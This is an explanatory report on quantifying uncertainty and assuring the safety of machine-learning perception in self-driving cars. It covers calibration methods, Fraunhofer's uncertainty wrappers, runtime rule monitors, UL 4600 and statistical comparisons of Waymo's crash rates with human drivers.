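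*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (Kläs, 2018) argues that realistically estimating an answer's uncertainty may require different inputs than producing an accurate answer. For example, a rain sensor helps predict how often a network will confuse a 50 speed limit sign with an 80 sign, though it doesn't help the network tell them apart.

### Temperature scaling, ensembles and dropout

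The simplest correction is temperature scaling. Developers divide every raw score by one number, T, before applying softmax, and choose T so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible on images held back from training. With raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the top class gets 94% confidence at T = 1 and 74% at T = 2. Raising T lowers the network's confidence but keeps the classes in the same order, so the network still makes the same mistakes. A single T also cannot correct a network whose confidence is too high in fog but matches its accuracy in sunshine.

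A deep ensemble consists of M networks that start training from different random values. Developers average their outputs:

p(y | x) = (1/M) × Σ pₘ(y | x)

Here pₘ(y | x) is network m's confidence in class y for image x. Disagreement between the networks lowers the average and is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network to imitate an ensemble. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. For this method, developers leave it on after training, run the same image through the network many times and average the results in the same way.

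Both methods multiply the computation needed. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (2023) avoids this for traffic signs by running a different member of the ensemble on each video frame and combining the results. This keeps the benefits of a full ensemble.

Older comparisons mostly favoured ensembles. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) reported that Monte Carlo dropout could produce confident but wrong predictions where ensembles were much more robust. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2021) found that dropout did not assign high uncertainty to unfamiliar inputs in a two-dimensional toy problem. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2020) cited evidence that ensembles also cope better with distribution shift.

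Researchers still use ensembles for driving. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) combines several stop-sign detectors trained separately on the same data. The method sets any confidence below 0.20 to zero, so two detectors at 0.19 and 0.21 appear to disagree much more than they do. The shared training data is a more serious weakness, because every detector may fail in conditions missing from it.

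*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) shows that networks can agree closely and still share the same error. Ten networks learned to predict how a bumper beam deforms in a crash, and nine of them had errors of about 2.5% on simulations they had not trained on. In two of the five test simulations, these nine agreed almost perfectly, with uncertainty bands only 2.4 to 3.7 millimetres wide, but the correct value lay outside the band at nearly every moment. Predicting deformation is a different task from recognising signs, but the result supports the advice of Salay and colleagues to run recognisers with different training sets side by side.

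### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. For traffic signs, developers need n labelled images that the network did not train on, and they choose a permitted error rate α. They then:

1. calculate s = 1 − (confidence in the correct sign) for each of the n images;
2. sort the values of s from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the limit q;
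3. report, for each new image, every sign with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

Suppose the nine values of s are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.40 and 0.65, and α is 10%. Since 10 × 0.9 = 9, q is the ninth smallest value, 0.65, and the set includes every sign with a confidence of at least 35%. If the model has 94% confidence in "50" for an image, the set contains only that sign. If the confidences are 50% for "50", 42% for "80" and 8% for "30", the set is {50, 80}, and a car programmed to be cautious would keep to the lower limit.

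The set misses the correct sign only if the new image has a higher s than all nine others. If the ten images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, this happens at most one time in ten. The general guarantee is:

P(the set contains the correct sign) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any network, although a poor one produces larger sets. Stricter guarantees need more images. With nine images, a 95% guarantee would use position 10, which does not exist, so the set would have to include every sign. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 images to be useful, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999.

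Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a car. Summer images are not exchangeable with one from a snowstorm, and similar frames of one sign also break the assumption. Even when it holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all images. If 10% of images are foggy, prediction sets that contain the correct sign 93% of the time in clear weather and 63% of the time in fog still reach 90% overall.

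### How a wrapper works

Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the wrapper in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*. It treats the network as a sealed unit and estimates the probability of one specified failure, for example that the network reports "speed limit 50" for some other sign. Böhm, Broy and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Engineering of Collaborative Embedded Systems*, describe three sources of uncertainty that the estimate has to cover:

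| Source | Example | How the wrapper covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Model fit | The network confuses two similar signs in a clear image | Ordinary testing of the network |
| Input quality | Rain, low sun or a dirty lens | A decision tree that groups inputs by measured conditions |
| Scope compliance | A network built for Germany runs in New York | A check of, for example, the car's GPS position |

The poster *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, by Kläs and Jöckel, illustrates the result with invented upper limits on the probability of error, at 99.99% confidence. For the same "speed limit 50" output, the limit is 0.2% in dry weather in Germany and 1.7% in rain. In New York it is 100%, so the wrapper gives no assurance there.

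Nobody can collect representative data from everywhere outside the intended scope, so Kläs and Sembach assume that every output there is wrong. The total then follows from two estimates:

u = 1 − (1 − u_scope) × (1 − u_quality)

If the chance that the car is out of scope is 2% and the limit for rain is 1.7%, the total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.983 = 3.7%.

To build the decision tree, developers run the network on labelled images and record whether each output was right, together with quality factors such as rainfall and darkness. An algorithm splits the images using the yes-or-no question that best separates right outputs from wrong ones, such as whether rainfall exceeds 4 millimetres an hour, then splits each group in the same way. The final groups are the leaves of the tree. Because the algorithm chose the questions to suit these images, the error rates in the leaves may be too low, so developers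 count the errors again on separate calibration data. They remove leaves with too few examples and calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate in each remaining leaf.

Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, call an uncertainty estimate "dependable" if it is an upper bound justified at a stated confidence level. They point out that ensembles generally have no such statistical guarantee.

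### One leaf by hand

Suppose a leaf for light rain in daylight contains 200 calibration images and the network misreads four. The observed error rate is 2%. The upper bound at 99.9% confidence is the error rate p at which the chance of four or fewer errors is one in 1,000:

Σ C(200, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.001, summed from i = 0 to 4

C(200, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 200. The solution is p = 7.2%, so the wrapper would attach 7.2% to every output in this leaf. Other leaves give:

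| Images in the leaf | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 7.2% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 3.2% |
| 956 | 0 | 0% | 0.72% |

With no errors, the bound is roughly 6.9/n. This is the rule of three with a larger constant, because the confidence level is 99.9% instead of 95%.

### The traffic-sign experiment

A car's camera captures each sign in many frames, so the Fraunhofer researchers extended the wrapper to series of images in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023). Their data were 1,307 series of German photographs, each with about 30 images taken as a car approached a sign. They used 522 series for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing.

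The photographs came without weather records, so the researchers added nine kinds of artificial defect, including rain, haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens. They based realistic combinations of these defects on German weather data and street locations. They made 28 versions of each calibration and test series and took ten successive images from each version, giving 109,760 calibration images. Every leaf had to contain at least 200 images, and the confidence level was 99.9%.

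The network alone misclassified 7.89% of the test images. Taking a majority vote over the images of a sign seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% after ten images. If errors in successive images were independent, a vote over ten images would be wrong for fewer than one in 1,000 signs.

The time-series wrapper gives the tree four more inputs about the series: the share of images that agree with the majority, the number of images, the number of different answers, and the combined certainty of the images that agree. Groß and colleagues compared it with simpler ways to estimate the uncertainty of the vote. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of error and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output. A lower score is better. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from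 estimates below the observed error rate.

| Estimate of the vote's uncertainty | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Latest image's estimate only | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all estimates so far | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Highest estimate so far | 0.0588 | Below 0.000001 |
| Lowest estimate so far | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

Multiplying the estimates treats the images as independent, which caused by far the most overconfidence. Estimating 5.57% for every image would give a baseline score of 0.0557 × 0.9443 = 0.0526. Taking the highest estimate does worse than this baseline, and the other simple methods improve on it by less than 10%. The time-series wrapper improves on the baseline by about a third, which is substantial but leaves most of the errors hard to predict.

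The lowest bound, 0.72%, applied to 65.9% of the test images. The single-image wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to just over half that share of images.

The developers also compared wrappers with conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023). Wrappers gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, a task that conformal prediction was not designed for. For sets of answers, a combination of the two adapted best to different conditions. This would help with foggy images, on which a guarantee that holds on average can fail.

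### Counting blood cells

The medical study by Jöckel and colleagues applies wrappers to flow cytometry, in which a machine passes cells through laser light one at a time and measures the signals. Small neural networks then identify the cells. Doctors use the proportions of cell types to diagnose disorders of the immune system, so they need to know how far off these proportions might be.

The researchers add up the wrapper's estimates across a blood sample. Suppose a sample has 65,000 cells, and the network labels 20,000 of them as lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, each with an error bound of 0.5%. The other 45,000 each have a bound of 0.4%. The true lymphocyte count could then be between 19,900 (20,000 × 0.995) and 20,180 (20,000 + 45,000 × 0.004), which is 30.6% to 31.0% of the cells. Doctors can also see on a plot which cells have uncertain labels and judge whether the uncertainty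 matters.

This range limits the average number of errors over many samples. If one patient's cells all look unusual in the same way, the errors would cluster in that patient and the true count could lie well outside the range.

The study used blood from 100 healthy donors, with 33 samples for calibration. These contained about 2.3 million cells but provide evidence about differences among only 33 people. For lymphocytes, the simplest wrapper scored 0.00311, compared with 0.00468 for a constant estimate. Including the network's own answer as a quality factor improved the score to 0.00286. The study did not include a scope check because all the samples came from the intended population. A hospital would need one because the patients it wants to diagnose are the most likely to differ from healthy donors.

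### From an estimate to an action

In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana survey four responses to a doubtful output: withhold it, pass the case to another model, pass the case to a human expert, or tell the user how uncertain the output is. Retinal screening software, for example, can withhold an output by rejecting a blurred photograph before the classifier gives a result.

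If a car used only the traffic-sign outputs with the 0.72% bound, it would abstain on 34% of images. Assuming the bound holds, those withheld images would contain more than nine-tenths of the errors, and the network would be wrong on at least 15% of them. Whether abstaining this often is acceptable depends on the fallback. For a speed limit, the car could use a map or keep to the lower of two possible limits, but doing nothing at a stop sign would be dangerous.

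In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022), the example is a truck that follows another closely. A network estimates the grip between the leading truck's tyres and the road. More grip lets the leader stop sooner, so the follower is in danger if the estimate is too low. The safe fallback is to assume the highest possible grip and leave a longer gap. The researchers permitted a probability of 1 in 100,000 that the grip value was too low when a driver was supervising, and 1 in a million otherwise. The average gap in their simulation was:

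| How the follower chooses a value for the leader's grip | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worst case | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
| Estimate with a fixed margin set before use | 13.7 m | 32.4 m |
| Live estimate, replaced by the worst case if too uncertain | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| The lowest value that is safe enough, given the full range of uncertainty | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
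| The same, with a looser limit under supervision | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

The best method shortened the gap by 29% with fast reactions and 13% with slower ones. The gain disappears when estimates are imprecise and the limit is strict, because the truck then always uses the worst case. It also shrinks when several uncertain inputs share one risk limit, since each gets only part of it. Developers can adjust the limit to the situation, but ISO 26262 does not let them divide driving situations so finely that a hazard's ASIL becomes inappropriately low.

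The simulation assumed that the true uncertainty was known and normally distributed, but a wrapper has to estimate it from data. To support an error-rate limit of 1 in 100,000 at 99.9% confidence, a leaf would need about 690,000 images without an error. Even if all 109,760 calibration images in the traffic-sign experiment fell into one leaf and the network read every one correctly, the lowest limit they could support would be about 1 in 16,000.

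A safety argument can still use a weaker bound if other measures, such as a map or a second sensor, also reduce the risk. Developers would claim that the car acts on an output only when the probability of error is below a stated limit. They would then have to justify assuming that the calibration data represent real road conditions, that the car measures rain and darkness correctly, that the scope check works, and that the fallback is safe. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* argues that the effort is worthwhile because it increases availability, since a product no longer has to operate as if every situation were the worst case.

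### Where the bound can fail

A leaf's bound applies to the average error rate across all inputs in the leaf, including those that differ in ways the tree does not measure. Suppose 0.5% of the signs in the leaf with the 0.72% bound have stickers on them, and the network misreads all of these. The leaf's error rate could still be within its bound, but a commuter who passes one of these signs every day would get a wrong reading each time, with an estimated uncertainty below 1%. The developers respond that people can read the tree, so an expert may notice that it does not check for stickers. This is an advantage over an ensemble, but it depends on the expert thinking of stickers.

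Measuring some quality factors itself requires perception. Gerber and colleagues suggest that a neural network could detect rain for the wrapper, but that network can also be wrong. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes a similar circular problem, in which engineers need assured perception to assure quantities that come from perception. The traffic-sign experiment also started from images of signs that had already been detected. A wrapper around the classifier gives no warning about a sign that the car never detects.

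Adding quality factors makes the leaves more specific but leaves fewer images in each. With the minimum of 200 images, a leaf's error bound can't fall below 3.4%. The 99.9% confidence applies to each leaf separately. A tree of the depth used in the traffic-sign experiment can have up to 256 leaves, and if each bound had an independent 0.1% chance of being too low, there would be a 23% chance that at least one was too low.

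Neighbouring leaves can also give very different uncertainty estimates. In a pedestrian-detection example from Gerber and colleagues, the estimated uncertainty is 16% at a distance of 11.450 metres and 43% at 11.451 metres. If the threshold for the fallback lies between those two values, a tiny measurement error could switch the fallback on and off. Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother alternatives on about 400,000 simulated cases. All softened the jumps, but they were harder to interpret and took more computing, and none gave better estimates overall. They conclude that the choice of method depends on the use.

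Correlation between frames weakens the published bounds more than any of this. The calibration images came from only 392 series, and one series contributed up to 280 altered images, enough to fill a leaf. The standard calculation does not correct for this. If each series counted as one independent test, a leaf containing all 392 without an error would have a bound of 1.7%, more than twice the reported 0.72%. That correction is probably too severe, since images of the same sign in fog and in low sun provide some new evidence.

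The time-series wrapper addresses another part of this problem by learning from data how much a repeated answer reduces the error rate, instead of assuming that successive images are independent. Its estimates showed no overconfidence on 392 series held out from calibration, which is good evidence that the bounds hold under the experiment's conditions. But the same software added the rain and dirt to both the calibration and test images, so the test doesn't show whether the bounds hold in real rain. Groß and colleagues expect them to, because the artificial defects are highly realistic and other researchers have reported similar gains from combining images.

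The developers rely on the scope check to handle new conditions, but they left it out of both the traffic-sign and blood-cell studies. A GPS position can be used to detect that a car has left Germany, but not that a sign design is new or a camera has been replaced. Fraunhofer IESE has since tested statistical measures of how far current inputs differ from the development data, for traffic signs and for detecting people. Such a measure could detect a new camera, but developers would still have to convert the measured difference into a probability that the network is out of scope.

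All these wrapper experiments come from the institute that developed the method. The institute also contributed to DIN SPEC 92005, a free German specification published in January 2024. The specification sets requirements for estimating uncertainty in machine learning and uses wrappers as an example of how to meet them. Kläs was deputy chair of the group that wrote it, according to Fraunhofer IESE.

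### Monitors that check rules

Some recent monitors for ISO/PAS 8800 check whether a component's behaviour follows a fixed rule, without using probabilities. Yang and Wang (2025) propose one called FAME in *Taming Silent Failures*. Safety engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about time, and software turns it into a small monitoring program. If the component breaks the rule, the car can stop, switch to a backup or slow down.

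Yang and Wang used a driving simulator to test a monitor that checks a pedestrian detector against a rule. Once the detector classified something within 30 metres as a pedestrian, it had to keep detecting that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The detector failed the safety requirement in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare and hidden pedestrians, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. For example, it raised an alarm when glare made a pedestrian disappear from the detector's output for 12 frames. The monitor gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios.

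The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of failures caught runs from 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that up to 3.6% of ordinary runs could produce a false alarm. They also measured failures against the same requirement that the monitor checks, which favours the monitor.

A rule like this needs no calibration data, and engineers can trace it directly to a safety goal. It also uses the order of frames, so a flickering detection triggers a warning instead of complicating the statistics. But it depends on the detector's own confidence, as Qualcomm's 0.80 limit for hands-off driving does. In the two failures that FAME missed, the detector had classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang propose another rule against that mistake, but checking it requires the object's true class, which is not available while driving.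 An independent sensor, such as the radar that triggers SMIRK's camera check, would at least signal to the monitor that something is there.

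## Driverless fleets: UL 4600, approval rules and risk measured on the road

Most of the systems described so far have a driver who can step in when the software is wrong. A robotaxi has no driver, so its operator must show that the vehicle is acceptably safe on its own. UL 4600 is a US standard for making that argument. Waymo, a robotaxi company, has also driven enough miles to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

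### What UL 4600 requires

UL published the first edition of UL 4600, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, in 2020. The current third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

UL 4600 covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, so a company can't rely on an attentive driver the way Uber did in Tempe. The safety case covers what UL calls the "item", which can extend beyond the car to anything its safety depends on, such as roadside equipment or support services. The standard also covers deliberate damage to the sensors.

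UL 4600 requires a safety case built from claims and gives long lists of topics the case has to consider, called prompts, but it does not prescribe a design. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for sensors and for object tracking, the function that lost the pedestrian's history in Tempe. An unofficial summary, ai-vnv's *UL 4600*, lists machine learning claims about the reliability of AI components, the quality of training data, the accuracy of labels and the management of data sets. A company with a pedestrian detector would have to argue each of these points for its own data.

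The prompts are also the standard's first defence against unknown hazards, because they record things that other engineers have overlooked. No list can be complete, and UL expects design teams to add their own items. It describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so a company could address every prompt and still miss a hazard that causes a serious crash.

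Under UL 4600, the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and defends them in the safety case. The standard sets no acceptable crash rate or miss rate. This makes it usable for many kinds of vehicle, but as with ISO/PAS 8800, two companies could conform to it and accept different levels of risk.

### Indicators that a claim has failed

Some assumptions in a safety case will turn out to be wrong after release. UL 4600 deals with this through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits, each tied to a particular claim. If a measurement crosses its limit, the claim is false and the argument that rests on it no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt.

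Suppose a safety case claims that the car loses track of a nearby pedestrian for more than half a second in at most one encounter in 10,000. The company counts these losses across its fleet. By the rule of three, about 30,000 independent encounters without a loss would support the claim at 95% confidence, and a fleet in busy city centres meets that many pedestrians quickly. If losses are more frequent than claimed, engineers learn that the detector or the safety argument needs fixing long before crash statistics could show it.

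This kind of indicator has two weaknesses. The car can count a pedestrian its tracker lost only if another sensor, or a later check of the recordings, shows that someone was there. Engineers can also attach an indicator only to an assumption they have written down. If they never stated that the tracker keeps an object's history when its class changes, they won't measure how often it loses that history.

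### How many miles without a death

Deaths are the outcome that matters most, but they are too rare to measure quickly. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to match the US human rate, which was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With the zero-failure bound from the first section, the answer at 95% confidence is:

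2.996 / (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover this distance. According to Waymo (2026), its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they would cover the same distance in about 16 months.

The target number of miles without a fatal crash depends on the human rate chosen. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts that rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, which gives a target of 214 to 272 million miles. The human rate is higher on the streets where Waymo operates. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 vehicles involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of human driving there, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, which lowers the target to 136 million miles.

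Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. The bound requires a record free of deaths, however, and Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. Its published rates imply three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death. The mileage needed rises with each one that was fatal:

| Fatal crashes on the record | Miles needed to match 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed to match 2.2 per 100 million |
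|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Waymo's fatal crash rate would therefore be below the local rate with one fatal crash but slightly above it with two. The company says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

### Crashes that happen more often

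Less severe crashes provide stronger statistical evidence. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below follow from its published crash reductions. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals that treat the human crash rate as known.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
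|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These counts include all crashes, regardless of fault. The largest improvement is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. In the latest peer-reviewed version, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

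The reduction has also been stable. Kusano and colleagues had found 80% fewer injury crashes at 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A result this large and consistent is hard to explain as luck. The main doubt is whether the human crash rate is the right comparison.

### Choosing the human benchmark

The figures for human drivers come from police reports, which omit many minor crashes, whereas robotaxi companies have had to report even light contact. For injury crashes, Waymo corrects for an official estimate that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not correct the figures for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

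Crash rates also depend on the unit counted. In 2022, US police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 makes the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

Crash rates vary within a city too. Waymo weights the human crash rate toward the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. It can't adjust for the time of day in the same way, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

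Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, read the reports on 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised test cars from several companies. For each crash, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and they kept the 22% for which the answer was yes or maybe. They did this instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported.

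In about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but this is only weak evidence about deaths, because human drivers would average about one fatal crash over the same distance and have a one-in-three chance of none.

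The judgement about calling the police is subjective, and the study is a preprint. But its result agrees with Waymo's, even though the two methods have different weaknesses. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

The two benchmarks differ most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the one Teoh and colleagues use is 1.27. The gap arises partly because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and dangerous districts, and partly because the IIHS study covers a larger urban area. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than either benchmark, but the reduction is 90% against the first and 76% against the second.

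### Objections and replies

For crashes of all severities, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low San Francisco figure. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than human drivers', but this is based on only two crashes. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo had 1.19 times as many crashes with cyclists per mile as human drivers, but that ratio is based on three crashes and has an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's longer record includes nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

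Another objection is that many robotaxis drive empty, so fewer people are in them to be hurt. The robotaxi was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, and Teoh and colleagues accept that this accounts for part of the reduction in injuries. Waymo replies that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

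The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it may be too easy. Waymo answers that comparing with the average shows how its service changes current risk, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also compares its software in simulation with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims even when compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment.

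*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that dividing crashes by miles does not make a comparison valid if the places and driving conditions differ. Waymo's weighting partly addresses this criticism. But in the IIHS study, almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody can tell how much this difference affects the result without mileage for each type of road.

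*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report, without using mileage. It can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, but its findings on intersection and single-vehicle crashes point in the same direction as Waymo's.

### What a fleet rate hides

A crash rate reflects everything that helps the car avoid crashes, including several kinds of sensor, the planning software, remote staff who advise the car and other road users who brake in time. If the camera's pedestrian detector missed one person in 20 but the lidar found them all, the crash rate might not change. The weakness would matter if the company removed a sensor to save money, or entered a city where fog or snow made the lidar less reliable. None of the five cities gets much snow, so Waymo's record provides no evidence of how well its cars would drive in snow.

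Results for a single city can also be weaker evidence than they appear. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but human drivers would have averaged only about 1.9 such crashes over the 8.6 million miles it drove there. A fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

Waymo combines all its software versions in one record, because splitting the miles would make the statistics weaker. If a new release caused injury crashes at the human rate, it would have about 15 in a week of 4 million miles instead of three. The overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, although the company would certainly notice 15 injury crashes in a week. A release twice as dangerous as the last would be harder to detect, because it would cause about five injury crashes a week, and the old software would have five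 or more by chance in about one week in seven.

To show that it causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers, a new Waymo release must drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, which takes the fleet about three and a half weeks. Showing that it is no worse than Waymo's own past record takes about 271 million miles, or more than a year, and the company will have changed the software again by then. Crashes provide less evidence about each update as the fleet becomes safer.

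Waymo therefore tests each software release against acceptance criteria before use and sets out its argument for the release in a safety case. It uses its crash record to check whether that process works, not to approve software.

### Building a failure rate from small regions

Engineers can estimate the reliability of a single component from its behaviour on individual inputs. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) start with hazards to the whole vehicle and use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to find how often a classifier can be allowed to fail. They then estimate how often it does fail from the operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in use, and local robustness, which is the share of inputs close to a given one that the model still classifies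 correctly.

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in one cell should have the same correct label. Engineers choose the size by finding the smallest distance between two examples with different labels.
2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that an input in use falls in cell i. A standard statistical method spreads each recorded example over its surroundings to produce a smooth density.
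3. Test the model on random inputs from each cell to estimate λᵢ, the share it gets wrong.
4. Combine the cells into one failure rate, λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ, and use the uncertainty in the estimates to calculate an upper bound.

The sum is a weighted average, like the retinal classifier's overall error rate in the first section, but over cells instead of sharp and blurred photographs. If the car moves to a place where difficult inputs are more common, engineers can change the weights and recalculate the rate without retesting the model, but they can't update a fleet's crash rate this way.

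Dong and colleagues first tried the method on three artificial data sets, in which each input is a point in a square:

| Data set | Cells | Errors on test data | Estimated failure rate | Published upper bound, 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

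The published bounds may be too tight. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the bounds match it only if the figures labeled as variances are really standard deviations. If the labels are correct, the bound for the main example should be 0.88%, not 0.49%.

A more worrying problem is that the estimates are far below the test errors. If the data follow the operational profile, as the method assumes, the errors on test data estimate the same failure rate, yet with sparse data the two figures differ almost tenfold. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' robustness on these simple data.

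Another likely cause is how the method treats cells that contain no labelled example. It assumes the model's most common answer in the cell is correct, so if the model is wrong throughout the cell, the method records no errors there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong in regions where a model performs very poorly. For a car, those regions are likely to include scenes missing from the collected data, such as a person pushing a loaded bicycle across a dark road.

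### From points to photographs

A photograph has thousands of pixels, so there are far too many cells to test. Dong and colleagues use a neural network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from these, and test a random sample of small regions around real images. They applied this to standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs, to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines, and to a wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign.

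The results were useful for comparing models. Training on deliberately altered images, which usually makes a model more robust, lowered the estimated failure rate for the digits, the photographs and the underwater vehicle. For the traffic-sign robot, the same training reduced mean average precision from 0.98 to 0.81. The estimates showed that this training could make the robot less reliable overall, which a test of robustness alone would not have shown.

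Several of the method's seven assumptions are hard to meet on a road:

| Assumption | Why it is hard to meet |
|---|---|
| The data represent the conditions of use | Developers often balance their data deliberately, and conditions change |
| The smallest distance between classes is known | New data may contain a closer pair |
| All inputs within a cell are equally likely | Real changes, such as in lighting, follow their own patterns |
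| Estimates for different cells are independent | One defect can affect many cells |
| For images, only the choice of sampled regions adds uncertainty | The operational profile and the robustness tests have errors too |

Dong and colleagues consider some of these problems easier for self-driving cars, because companies have recorded millions of miles of driving. These records would help most with the operational profile and less with the correct labels, which people still have to supply for unfamiliar scenes. The method also covers only classification, not where an object is, how early the model detects it or whether the software tracks it.

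Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) add in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that the method focuses on design rather than monitoring in use, needs much manual work and does not fully explain how its arguments fit into a vehicle's safety case. One of them, Xingyu Zhao, also worked on the original method.

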